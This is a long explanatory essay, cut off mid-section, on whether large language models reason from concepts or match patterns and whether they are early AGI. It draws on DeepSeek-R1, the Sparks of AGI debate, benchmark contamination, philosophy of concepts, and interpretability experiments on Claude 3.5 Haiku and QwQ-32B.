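# Do the most advanced language models reason, and are they an early form of artificial general intelligence?

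## How language models work and where the claim of early general intelligence began

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The strongest models now solve problems that people solve by reasoning, and since 2023 some researchers and companies have described them as an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning an AI with the breadth and depth of human cognitive ability. Whether that description fits depends partly on how the models produce their answers.

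### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." A typical tokenizer keeps the common words whole and splits the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den", which makes seven tokens with the full stop. Splitting rare words lets a vocabulary of fixed size cover names and terms that it doesn't contain as whole words.

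Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

A good model of English gives "the cat sat" a much higher probability than "sat cat the". To write, the software picks a token from the model's probability distribution for the next token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. It repeats this thousands of times for a long answer.

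The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers in its neural network. Large models have many billions of weights, and training sets their values. Nobody has to label the training text, because the correct prediction at each point is the token that comes next in the text. After the model makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since the error is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

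Some knowledge of grammar, arithmetic and the world helps to predict text, so weights that capture it lower the error, even though nothing in this procedure specifies it. For example, older systems stored one fixed list of numbers for the word "bank", whether the sentence concerned money or a river. Present models compute the numbers from the surrounding words, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, so the two senses get different numbers. A pattern of activity that carries information in this way is called a representation. Much of the dispute over reasoning concerns how abstract these representations are and whether the model's answers depend on them.

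After training, the weights stay fixed until developers train the model again. Anything the model uses from the current conversation must be in its context window, the limited number of tokens it can process at once. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the software sends the earlier messages to the model again with each new one.

### Reasoning models and agents

A model that has to answer immediately must do all its work in the computation that produces the first few tokens. Researchers found that models do better on hard problems when they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Even the instruction "Let's think step by step" alone helped. Each written step becomes part of the context, so later predictions can build on it.

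A reasoning model is an LLM trained with reinforcement learning to write intermediate steps without being prompted. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The method works well for problems with checkable answers, because a program can compare a number with the known solution or run code against tests.

The most useful public account comes from a Chinese company, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers took a model fresh from next-token training and had it generate sixteen answers to each question. They rewarded a correct final answer and a prescribed layout, and gave no reward for the quality of the steps. The algorithm then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

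Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has a normalized reward of roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because every attempt's reward then equals the mean.

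During this training the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised it to 86.7%. The written reasoning grew steadily longer, although the model was not rewarded for length, and it came to include checks and alternative approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning improves problem solving, but weaker evidence about how the model solves the problems. The reward depended only on the answer and its layout, and the written steps could in principle differ from the computation that produces the answer.

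Models can also act. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as an LLM plus a harness, the software that builds the model's prompts, carries out its actions and tracks the state of the task. Asked to repair a program, the model might write a command to run the tests. The harness runs them, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. This loop continues until the repair works or some limit stops it.

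A model's success or failure on a task may be due to the model or to the harness, the software around it. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with and without several harnesses on tasks that involve long texts. On one task, Outlier Memo Detection, the model scored 44% alone, 10% in one harness and 100% in another. The second harness lowered the model's score on a different task from 58% to 42%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites swings of nearly 48 percentage points for a single model, compared with the differences of 2 to 4 points between models that papers often present as real progress. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes inside a harness that alternates between generating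 proofs and checking them.

### The *Sparks* paper

The claim of early AGI predates reasoning models. In 2022 researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, got access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. In March 2023 Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that one could reasonably view this version as an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI system. They based this on the combined breadth and depth of its abilities. GPT-4 handled new and difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting, and in their judgement it came strikingly close to human performance in all of them.

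In the best-known test, Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making figures in mathematical documents. He told Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) that he had first tried mathematical puzzles and poetry analysis, but each time had wondered whether the answer was somewhere on the internet. GPT-4's code produced a rough but recognisable animal. Bubeck was confident that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, and he took the abstractness of the picture, with its head, horn and legs in place, as a sign that the model had the concept of a unicorn. In a follow-up described in a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted, the team deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the figure back into a unicorn, which it did.

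I think the follow-up is the stronger evidence, because memorising a drawing would not alone enable the model to identify the missing part.

The model could still have recalled most of the parts from other code in its training data, such as code for drawing horses, or unicorns in other drawing languages. Only a search of that data could show whether it did.

The researchers also tested GPT-4's physical common sense by asking it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three spaced rows, then resting the laptop on them, screen down and keyboard up, as a flat, rigid base for the next layer. It is unlikely to have memorized an answer for such an odd collection of objects. However, the evidence is a written plan that readers found sensible, and one plan shows little about how often the model would solve such problems.

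The team wrote its own tests because standard benchmarks had become too easy for GPT-4, Bubeck said, and the model might have seen them in training. He cited BIG-bench, a Google test suite whose makers had hidden an identifying code in it to guard against this. GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Exams for people were unsuitable for a different reason. GPT-4 outscored every human user on a set of mock Amazon interview questions for programmers, but such interviews are designed for candidates who will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 kept no memory between sessions.

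The researchers also looked for failures, and the clearest was in planning. Bubeck's favourite example starts from a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, and asks which single digit to change so that the total changes in a specified way. If the target is 595, changing the 3 to a 4 works. To find this, a solver has to try a digit, compute the result and go back if it is wrong. GPT-4 instead named a digit more or less at random and, because its wrong choice was then part of the context, went on to justify it. Next-token prediction makes this failure easy to understand, because the model committed to an answer before doing any of the search. A chain of thought lets the model search before it answers. The paper also raised the possibility that a new approach beyond next-word prediction might be needed.

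Bubeck said GPT-4 lacked memory and the ability to learn new concepts after training, and he thought it would qualify as full AGI if it had both. His claim was therefore more limited than the headlines about it, but it rested on tests that his own team had devised and judged.

### What outsiders could not check

Other researchers could not repeat those tests. The public version of GPT-4 had gone through further training to prevent harmful output, and Microsoft acknowledged that it was less powerful than the version in the paper. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that the paper was an example of companies using the research format for publicity, and pointed out that its introduction described the approach as subjective and informal. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, was less critical in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others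 Call It a Mirage* (2023), and found "some interesting phenomena" alongside "really over-the-top claims".

The training data posed a deeper problem. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, its architecture and how its dataset was built, as Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* reported. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that without the data, nobody outside could test whether GPT-4 reasoned or recalled. In *The Sparks of AGI?*, Marcus also objected to the wording of the claim. If "early" and "incomplete" can be stretched far enough, he asked, why would a calculator not count as an early and incomplete AGI? The breadth of ability that Bubeck's team reported distinguishes GPT-4 from a calculator, but it does not establish how much breadth is enough to count as early AGI.

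Marcus's worry about recall is known technically as contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that Horace He tested GPT-4 on easy problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from 2021, the year in which GPT-4's training data ended. The model regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. The problems are unlikely to have become much harder in that week, so memorisation is a much more likely explanation.

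This result weakens exam and contest scores as evidence more than it weakens the unicorn drawing, which Bubeck's team chose to avoid relying on public tests. GPT-4 may also have depended less on familiar wording than its predecessor, which got a business-school question wrong when its details were changed. A reader who commented on the article tried the same question on GPT-4 a few times and reported a correct answer every time.

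Contamination remained a problem after GPT-4. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on a popular set of 500 programming tasks. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem text, for some of the tasks. OpenAI compared the models to students who are shown the questions and solutions before a test. Such students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who have not seen them.

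Language models have advanced considerably since 2023, when Bubeck said that GPT-4 could not prove theorems beyond human knowledge. He imagined a successor proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean. According to Liu's timeline, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude and released in Lean.

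### Reasoning, generality and economic effect

Arguments about *Sparks* tended to treat reasoning, AGI and the effect on jobs as one subject. Whether a model reasons depends on how it reaches its answers. It may reason from concepts, using internal states that represent abstract properties or relations and work the same way across different wordings and contents. Or it may match patterns, in which case its success depends on how closely a problem resembles examples from its training. Whether a model is AGI depends on the range and level of its abilities, and Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* found little agreement on the threshold. The effect on jobs also depends on how people and firms use the system.

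A model could reason from concepts in mathematics and still fall short of AGI. GPT-4 would have fallen short by Bubeck's own standard, even if it reasoned this way, because it lacked memory and learning. The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, which skill at proofs would not enable it to do. Conversely, if AGI is defined only by performance, a system could qualify without anyone having established how it reached human level. It might have done so by matching patterns over an enormous store of examples.

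Whether language models reason or are an early form of general intelligence does not determine how they will affect work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor remarked in AI Snake Oil that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. They added that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator, though that figure leaves out the many occupations that shrank or changed drastically. Systems with modest abilities can also have large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expected GPT-4 to be useful for mundane, low-stakes but laborious tasks, and a system can take over much of that work without general intelligence or deep reasoning.

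## What it means to reason from concepts

Suppose Anna is Ben's parent, Carl is Anna's brother, and someone asks how Carl is related to Ben. A model that answers "uncle" may have remembered the answer, matched the question to similar ones, or worked it out from the relations between the three people. The correct answer alone doesn't show which. The differences are easier to see when the same rule appears in nonsense words:

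If x is a blick of y, and z is a dorp of x, then z is a fenn of y.

Suppose a dorp of a person's blick is that person's fenn. If Tavi is a blick of Oru, and Sen is a dorp of Tavi, then Sen is a fenn of Oru. "Blick" means parent, "dorp" means brother and "fenn" means uncle, but a solver can reach the conclusion from the rule without knowing this.

### Three explanations of a correct answer

If the model stored the answer, it repeats the reply that came with the question in its training data. If the model matches patterns, it succeeds because the problem resembles training examples in which "parent" and "brother" came shortly before "uncle". If it reasons from concepts, it has internal states that represent relations such as *parent of*, and it combines them in the same way regardless of who the people are or which words describe them. These explanations predict different results when the problem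 is changed.

| Change | Stored answer | Pattern matching | Reasoning from concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names: Anna, Ben and Carl become Ines, Tomas and Ravi | Fails, unless training included this version too | Usually succeeds, because the wording is still familiar | Succeeds |
| New contents: the nonsense rule replaces the family | Fails | Unreliable, depending on how many such puzzles the training data contained | Succeeds |
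| New structure: Oru is now a blick of Tavi | Fails | Tends to give the old answer, that Sen is a fenn of Oru | Finds that the rule doesn't apply |

The last row reverses a single fact, but Sen is still a dorp of Tavi. In family terms, Sen is now the brother of Oru's child, which doesn't make him Oru's uncle. The words are the same as before, so a system that answers by resemblance is likely to get it wrong.

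Pattern matching is the hardest of the three to define. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe its more careful version as interpolation, meaning that a model does well on inputs close to many training examples but fails to generalise reliably beyond them. This description depends on what counts as close. The nonsense puzzle differs greatly in wording from the question about Anna but has the same structure, and a model that treated the two as close because of their shared structure would be doing what reasoning from concepts requires. A sceptic therefore has to specify how closeness is measured before the test, because otherwise any success can be explained as pattern matching.

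*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that general mechanisms inside a model coexist with cruder rules of thumb. The same model might therefore reason about kinship but only match patterns in chemistry.

### Concepts and general rules

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a practical definition in which a concept has a rule that lets anyone who knows it recognise or produce new examples. Haiku and opportunity cost are concepts by this definition, but the Industrial Revolution is not, because it is a single historical episode. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* adds that one representation inside the model should track the same thing under its different descriptions. A model with the concept of an uncle would use one internal state for "uncle" and "parent's brother", and perhaps for "fenn" once it had read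 the rule.

Reasoning also requires a way to get from one representation to another. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Millière and Buckner distinguish computations that depend on particular contents from those that don't. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words. The logical rule that leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" works the same way whatever P and Q are about, and so does the rule about blicks.

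A strict reading of this standard would exclude people, because content affects how well they reason. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. They also do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, when it is about under-age drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers. People can still reason, so some sensitivity to content must be compatible with reasoning. The strength of the evidence against a model therefore depends on how far its accuracy falls when only the content changes.

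### The generality constraint and systematicity

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition for having concepts, called the generality constraint. A thinker must be able to combine each idea they have of a thing with each idea they have of a property. Someone who can think that Sen is tall and that Oru is kind must also be able to think that Sen is kind and that Oru is tall. A system that could handle "Sen is tall" but never "Oru is tall", even though it handled other sentences about Oru, would have only a response to one sentence and no concept of tallness.

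Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made a closely related point about relations. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity and contrasted it with the case of a traveller who memorises a phrase book. The traveller might learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because any entry can be learned without the rest. The stored-answer explanation predicts the same kind of gap in what a model can do.

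Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from this observation that mental representations have an internal structure, much as sentences do. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. In their view, the only good explanation available is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. They expected the same regularity in inference, so no mind should be able to infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q".

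They argued against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple connected units, like the artificial neural networks from which LLMs descend. They held that the design of such a network doesn't guarantee systematic thought, but they accepted that one could build a structured system out of a network. Their argument therefore leaves open whether an LLM can be systematic. It shows only that any systematic behaviour an LLM has must come from something it learned. It is also disputed whether free recombination is essential to concepts or only typical of human ones. The author's reply in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* discusses which features of conceptual thinking are essential.

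### Competence and performance

A person who knows the rule about blicks may still get a puzzle wrong. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, the underlying knowledge or ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but almost nobody can follow. They blame limited memory and attention, and point out that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper.

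A model can also perform well without any competence. It might name Sen, for example, only because the right answer in such puzzles is usually the person introduced last.

The distinction can be used to excuse any failure unless the excuse leads to testable predictions. If limited memory causes the errors, they should increase with the number of people in the puzzle and decrease when the model can write out its steps. They should not increase just because "parent" is replaced with "blick".

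Tests can mislead too. In experiments that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, on artificial data with restricted sentence structures. The networks put known words into familiar structures almost perfectly but failed almost completely on new structures, such as deeper nesting of phrases. Later researchers attributed these failures to superficial features of the test's format, and the networks improved significantly when those features were removed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that, unless abilities are all or nothing, a gap between people and models on one task doesn't prove that models lack the ability.

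*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the opposite problem, that a model can do well on exams about a concept it misunderstands. An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. It works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so examiners can choose questions that only someone who understands the concept will get all right. But a model may misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would, and still pass. For example, a child may think that any friendly man is an uncle, but no child thinks that uncles exist only in families of fewer than six people, so no exam tests for a misunderstanding like that.

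The 2026 talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* proposes studying AI with the methods scientists have developed to study concepts in animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. It also suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that the differences may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept". That is possible, but an unfamiliar pattern of errors is weak evidence by itself, because it could mean either that models have no concepts or that their concepts have different boundaries from ours.

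### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argues that even perfect conversation wouldn't prove that a machine thinks. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so he imagines that a very large team lists every one in which one party's replies are all sensible, and that a machine stores the list. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B, C. It can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking.

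This machine would also pass every test in the table above. The programmers would have listed the puzzle with every set of names, in nonsense words and with its facts reversed, so no choice of questions could expose it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He writes that Martians who processed information quite differently from us could be intelligent, and his argument excludes only certain processes, such as looking up replies. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows its lack of intelligence.

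Block considers the objection that nobody could build the machine. He starts with an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly.

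That is a fair reply about a definition, but it gives little reason to think that any actual model works like this. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. It couldn't hold even one bit for each of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences, let alone the conversations. Millière and Buckner cite research showing that LLMs can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data, although they memorise some passages word for word. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues in *Language and Thought* (2024) that copying lets a model avoid inference only if the prompt and the reply occurred together in training. Otherwise, the model still has to choose a suitable reply to copy, which is itself a hard problem.

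Lookup therefore can't explain everything LLMs do, though it can still explain particular exam results, such as GPT-4's on the old Codeforces problems. None of this is evidence against pattern matching, because very simple rules can produce new text. Block describes a 200-line program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. To "My father is afraid of everybody" it might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block suggests that a smaller list of conversations combined with tricks like these might do as well as most people.

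Asking harder questions exposes such tricks. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) uses Daniel Dennett's terms "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing" to distinguish a casual user from an expert looking for weaknesses. Alan Turing compared his test to an oral exam, which can reveal whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

### The stochastic parrot thesis

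In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell described language models as "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model produces text from the statistics of how words occur together, without access to what the words mean. Millière and Buckner point out that this thesis is mainly about meaning, though people often take it to be about memorisation. A model that never repeated a sentence from its training data could still be a stochastic parrot, so showing that models write new sentences doesn't refute the thesis.

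Bender and Alexander Koller had made the supporting argument in 2020 that a learner needs some connection between language and the world to learn what words mean. A model trained only on text lacks that connection, so it can't learn what the words mean, however much text it processes. A person who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would have a similar problem, because each definition would lead only to more Chinese words.

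Some philosophers reply that a word can refer to something its user has never experienced. People today can talk about Aristotle because their use of his name traces back to people who knew him, and a model's words may inherit their reference from human writing in the same way. Critics object that a speaker must intend to use the name as others did, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything.

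In another reply, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words, and that text is a rich source of information about these relations. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, for example, although no such machine exists. The puzzle about fenns supports a limited version of this view. A reader who didn't know that "blick" meant parent could still draw the right conclusion, because the inference depends only on how the rule connects the words. So a model might reason about relations even if Bender and her colleagues are right that its words don't refer to anything. But this doesn't show that models do reason this way, since the statistics they learn might only imitate the inferential connections that give words their meaning, as Millière and Buckner note.

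They also reject the common argument that LLMs can't reason because they only predict the next token. Predicting the next token is the goal of a model's initial training, but it doesn't fully describe what the trained model does, and models are later trained for other goals.

### Language, thought and consciousness

Rothschild argues that language itself explains much of what LLMs can do. When he drafted his chapter in 2024, the only AI systems that reasoned well across many subjects were those with extensive training on language. Systems trained on games, images or video had much narrower abilities. He attributes this to the way language leaves out irrelevant detail, which makes it far easier to predict what comes next. By his estimate, the message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while fifteen seconds of low-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million.

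Rothschild cautiously concludes that language may do more for human thought than communicate its results. He says a system trained without any language would refute his view if it continued videos in ways that showed good causal and social reasoning.

If Rothschild is right, LLMs get many of their abstractions ready-made from human writing. The word "uncle", for example, describes a man only by his place in a family. Such abstractions make both reasoning from concepts and pattern matching easier to learn, and Rothschild's standard for reasoning doesn't distinguish between the two. It requires only that a system regularly draw reasonable conclusions in many domains without simply reciting. In his example, GPT-4o predicts that an unopened toilet roll on a table with one short leg will roll towards the lower side. He considers the answer cogent, though a roll standing on its end would probably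 stay where it was.

By "reason" Rothschild means drawing conclusions, and he makes no claim about a model's other mental states. Some philosophers require more. Paul Boghossian holds that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, and on such a view a system without beliefs can't reason, however good its answers are. Reasoning from concepts, as defined here, requires neither beliefs of this kind nor consciousness. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes functional understanding, the ability to use information appropriately in different tasks, from the experience that goes with human understanding, and attributes only the functional kind to LLMs. The public may not make this distinction. In one survey that Millière and Buckner cite, 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and those who used it more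 tended to attribute more.

### Tests that would count

The easiest evidence to collect comes from rewording a puzzle the model can already solve. If a model solves the puzzle about Anna by reasoning from concepts, it should also solve it with new names, with nonsense words, and with the facts in a different order. It should also recognize when reversing a fact means the conclusion no longer follows. The reworded versions have to be new, because puzzles with invented words are common and the model may have been trained on them.

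Consistent use of a concept is harder to fake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the example that someone who understands haikus can define them, write one on any topic and tell them from other poems. Similarly, a model that understands fenns should be able to state the rule, pick out every fenn in an unfamiliar family tree and invent a family with exactly two. If it states the rule correctly and then breaks it, it may only have memorised the definition. Consistency isn't enough by itself, since a model can apply a wrong rule consistently.

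Neither test shows how the model reached its answers, so the remaining evidence has to come from inside the model. Millière and Buckner set two conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry the information, which researchers can check by training a simple program, called a probe, to read it from the model's activity. The model must also use the state, which researchers can check by changing the state (causal intervention). Suppose a probe finds a state with one value when Tavi is a blick of Oru and another when Oru is a blick of Tavi. Researchers then switch the state without changing the text. If the model relies on that state, it should stop naming Sen as a fenn of Oru, but its answers about who is a dorp of whom should stay the same. When the model makes a mistake without intervention, the state should often hold the wrong value, and correcting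 that value should correct the answer.

A result like this for one wording could come from a representation tied to that wording. A stronger test is to find the state using the English question about Anna, then switch it while the model works on the nonsense version. If the answer again changes as predicted, the model is using the same representation of the relation in both.

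## What the computation inside the models shows

Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by changing that representation while the model runs. Most of the work is figuring out what to change.

### Finding representations and testing them

A model passes each token through a stack of layers (80 in Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta). Each token has a long list of numbers, and each layer reads the list and adds to its numbers. A concept often corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that appears more strongly in the list when the concept applies. To find a "Texas" direction, researchers could average the lists over many sentences about Texas, then subtract the average over sentences about other states.

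Once researchers have a direction, they can delete it from the lists (ablation), add more of it (steering), or copy its strength from one run of the model into another (patching). Any large enough disturbance will change the output, regardless of what it represents, so a good experiment also needs a control, such as a random pattern of the same size.

Most neurons, the basic units of a model's layers, respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. To avoid this problem, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The substitute approximates Haiku's computation but has 30 million "features" in place of the neurons. Only a few features are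 active at any moment, and many have a meaning that people can recognise from the texts that activate them. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features strengthen or weaken which others on the way to the answer. The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, they suppress or activate the corresponding patterns in Haiku itself and look at what Haiku writes. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to fit the labels to the results.

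### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have stored this answer, matched a familiar pattern, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The graph contained the intermediate step, Texas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital city. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital together activated the features for saying "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

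Then they ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The same method worked with places that aren't American states, though some of these needed a stronger intervention.

Haiku can't have taken the Sacramento answer from a stored sentence, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and hardly anyone has written that Dallas is in California. The result is what we would expect if Haiku looks up the capital of whatever state its intermediate representation specifies. But the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so Haiku's preference for "Austin" came partly from this lookup and partly from plain association.

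### Concepts shared across languages

The Dallas and Oakland prompts differ by one word, so the swap doesn't show that the representation of a state is independent of wording. An experiment with three languages comes closer to showing this.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each case the graph had features for smallness, opposites and largeness that were active in many languages, along with separate features for the language of the prompt. The researchers then replaced one group of features at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing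 the language features changed the language of the answer.

These results fit the definition of reasoning from concepts well. Haiku represents a relation (being the opposite of) separately from the thing it applies to (smallness), and combines the two in the same way across different wordings. But the task is very easy, and the synonym swap worked only when the researchers activated the synonym features far above their ordinary strength. The change took hold at about four times that strength, and the researchers used six times. Activation this strong may put the model into states that it never reaches by itself.

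The sharing was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. English was the default output language. On translated paragraphs about many subjects, the overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared across languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

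### Rhymes chosen in advance

Researchers used rhyming couplets to test whether Haiku plans ahead. They expected to find that it doesn't, because a model writes one token at a time. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If Haiku were improvising, it would look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made Haiku write a different line ending in "habit". Injecting "green" made it write a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a word this way made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. The same interference at other positions in the line had no effect on the last word.

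The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features strengthened features that lead up to a comparison, which helps explain why Haiku wrote "like a". So training a model to predict the next token doesn't limit its computation to that token. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned ahead in the rest, or the method may have failed to detect the planning.

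### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they call existence proofs. These examples refute the claim that language models never take intermediate steps internally, but they don't show how often models do so. On the other three-quarters of the prompts, the models might use similar mechanisms that the tools can't detect, or many small associations that have no simple description.

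Even a successful graph covers a small fraction of what the model computes. The substitute copies Haiku's attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, without explaining it. In the experiment on opposites, one important interaction worked by redirecting attention, so the graph did not show it. People also have to interpret the graphs by hand. This took Anthropic a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a reasoning model may write many thousands of words on one problem.

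### Representations that change during reasoning

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler tools to study these long texts. It examines QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as it works on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about moving blocks from one arrangement to another with four actions such as "pick up" and "stack". Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but replaces the words, so "pick up" might become "attack" and "is on top of" might become "craves". It is like a larger version of the puzzle about blicks and dorps, but with the added difficulty that the new words have misleading meanings.

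QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the first mystery version, on which it wrote about 16,000 tokens per puzzle. Qwen2.5-32B, a comparable model without reasoning training, fell from 21% to zero. Across fifteen sets of replacement words, QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%, and it did worst when the words formed a coherent story, such as planting and harvesting. A solver that reasoned purely from structure would do equally well on every set.

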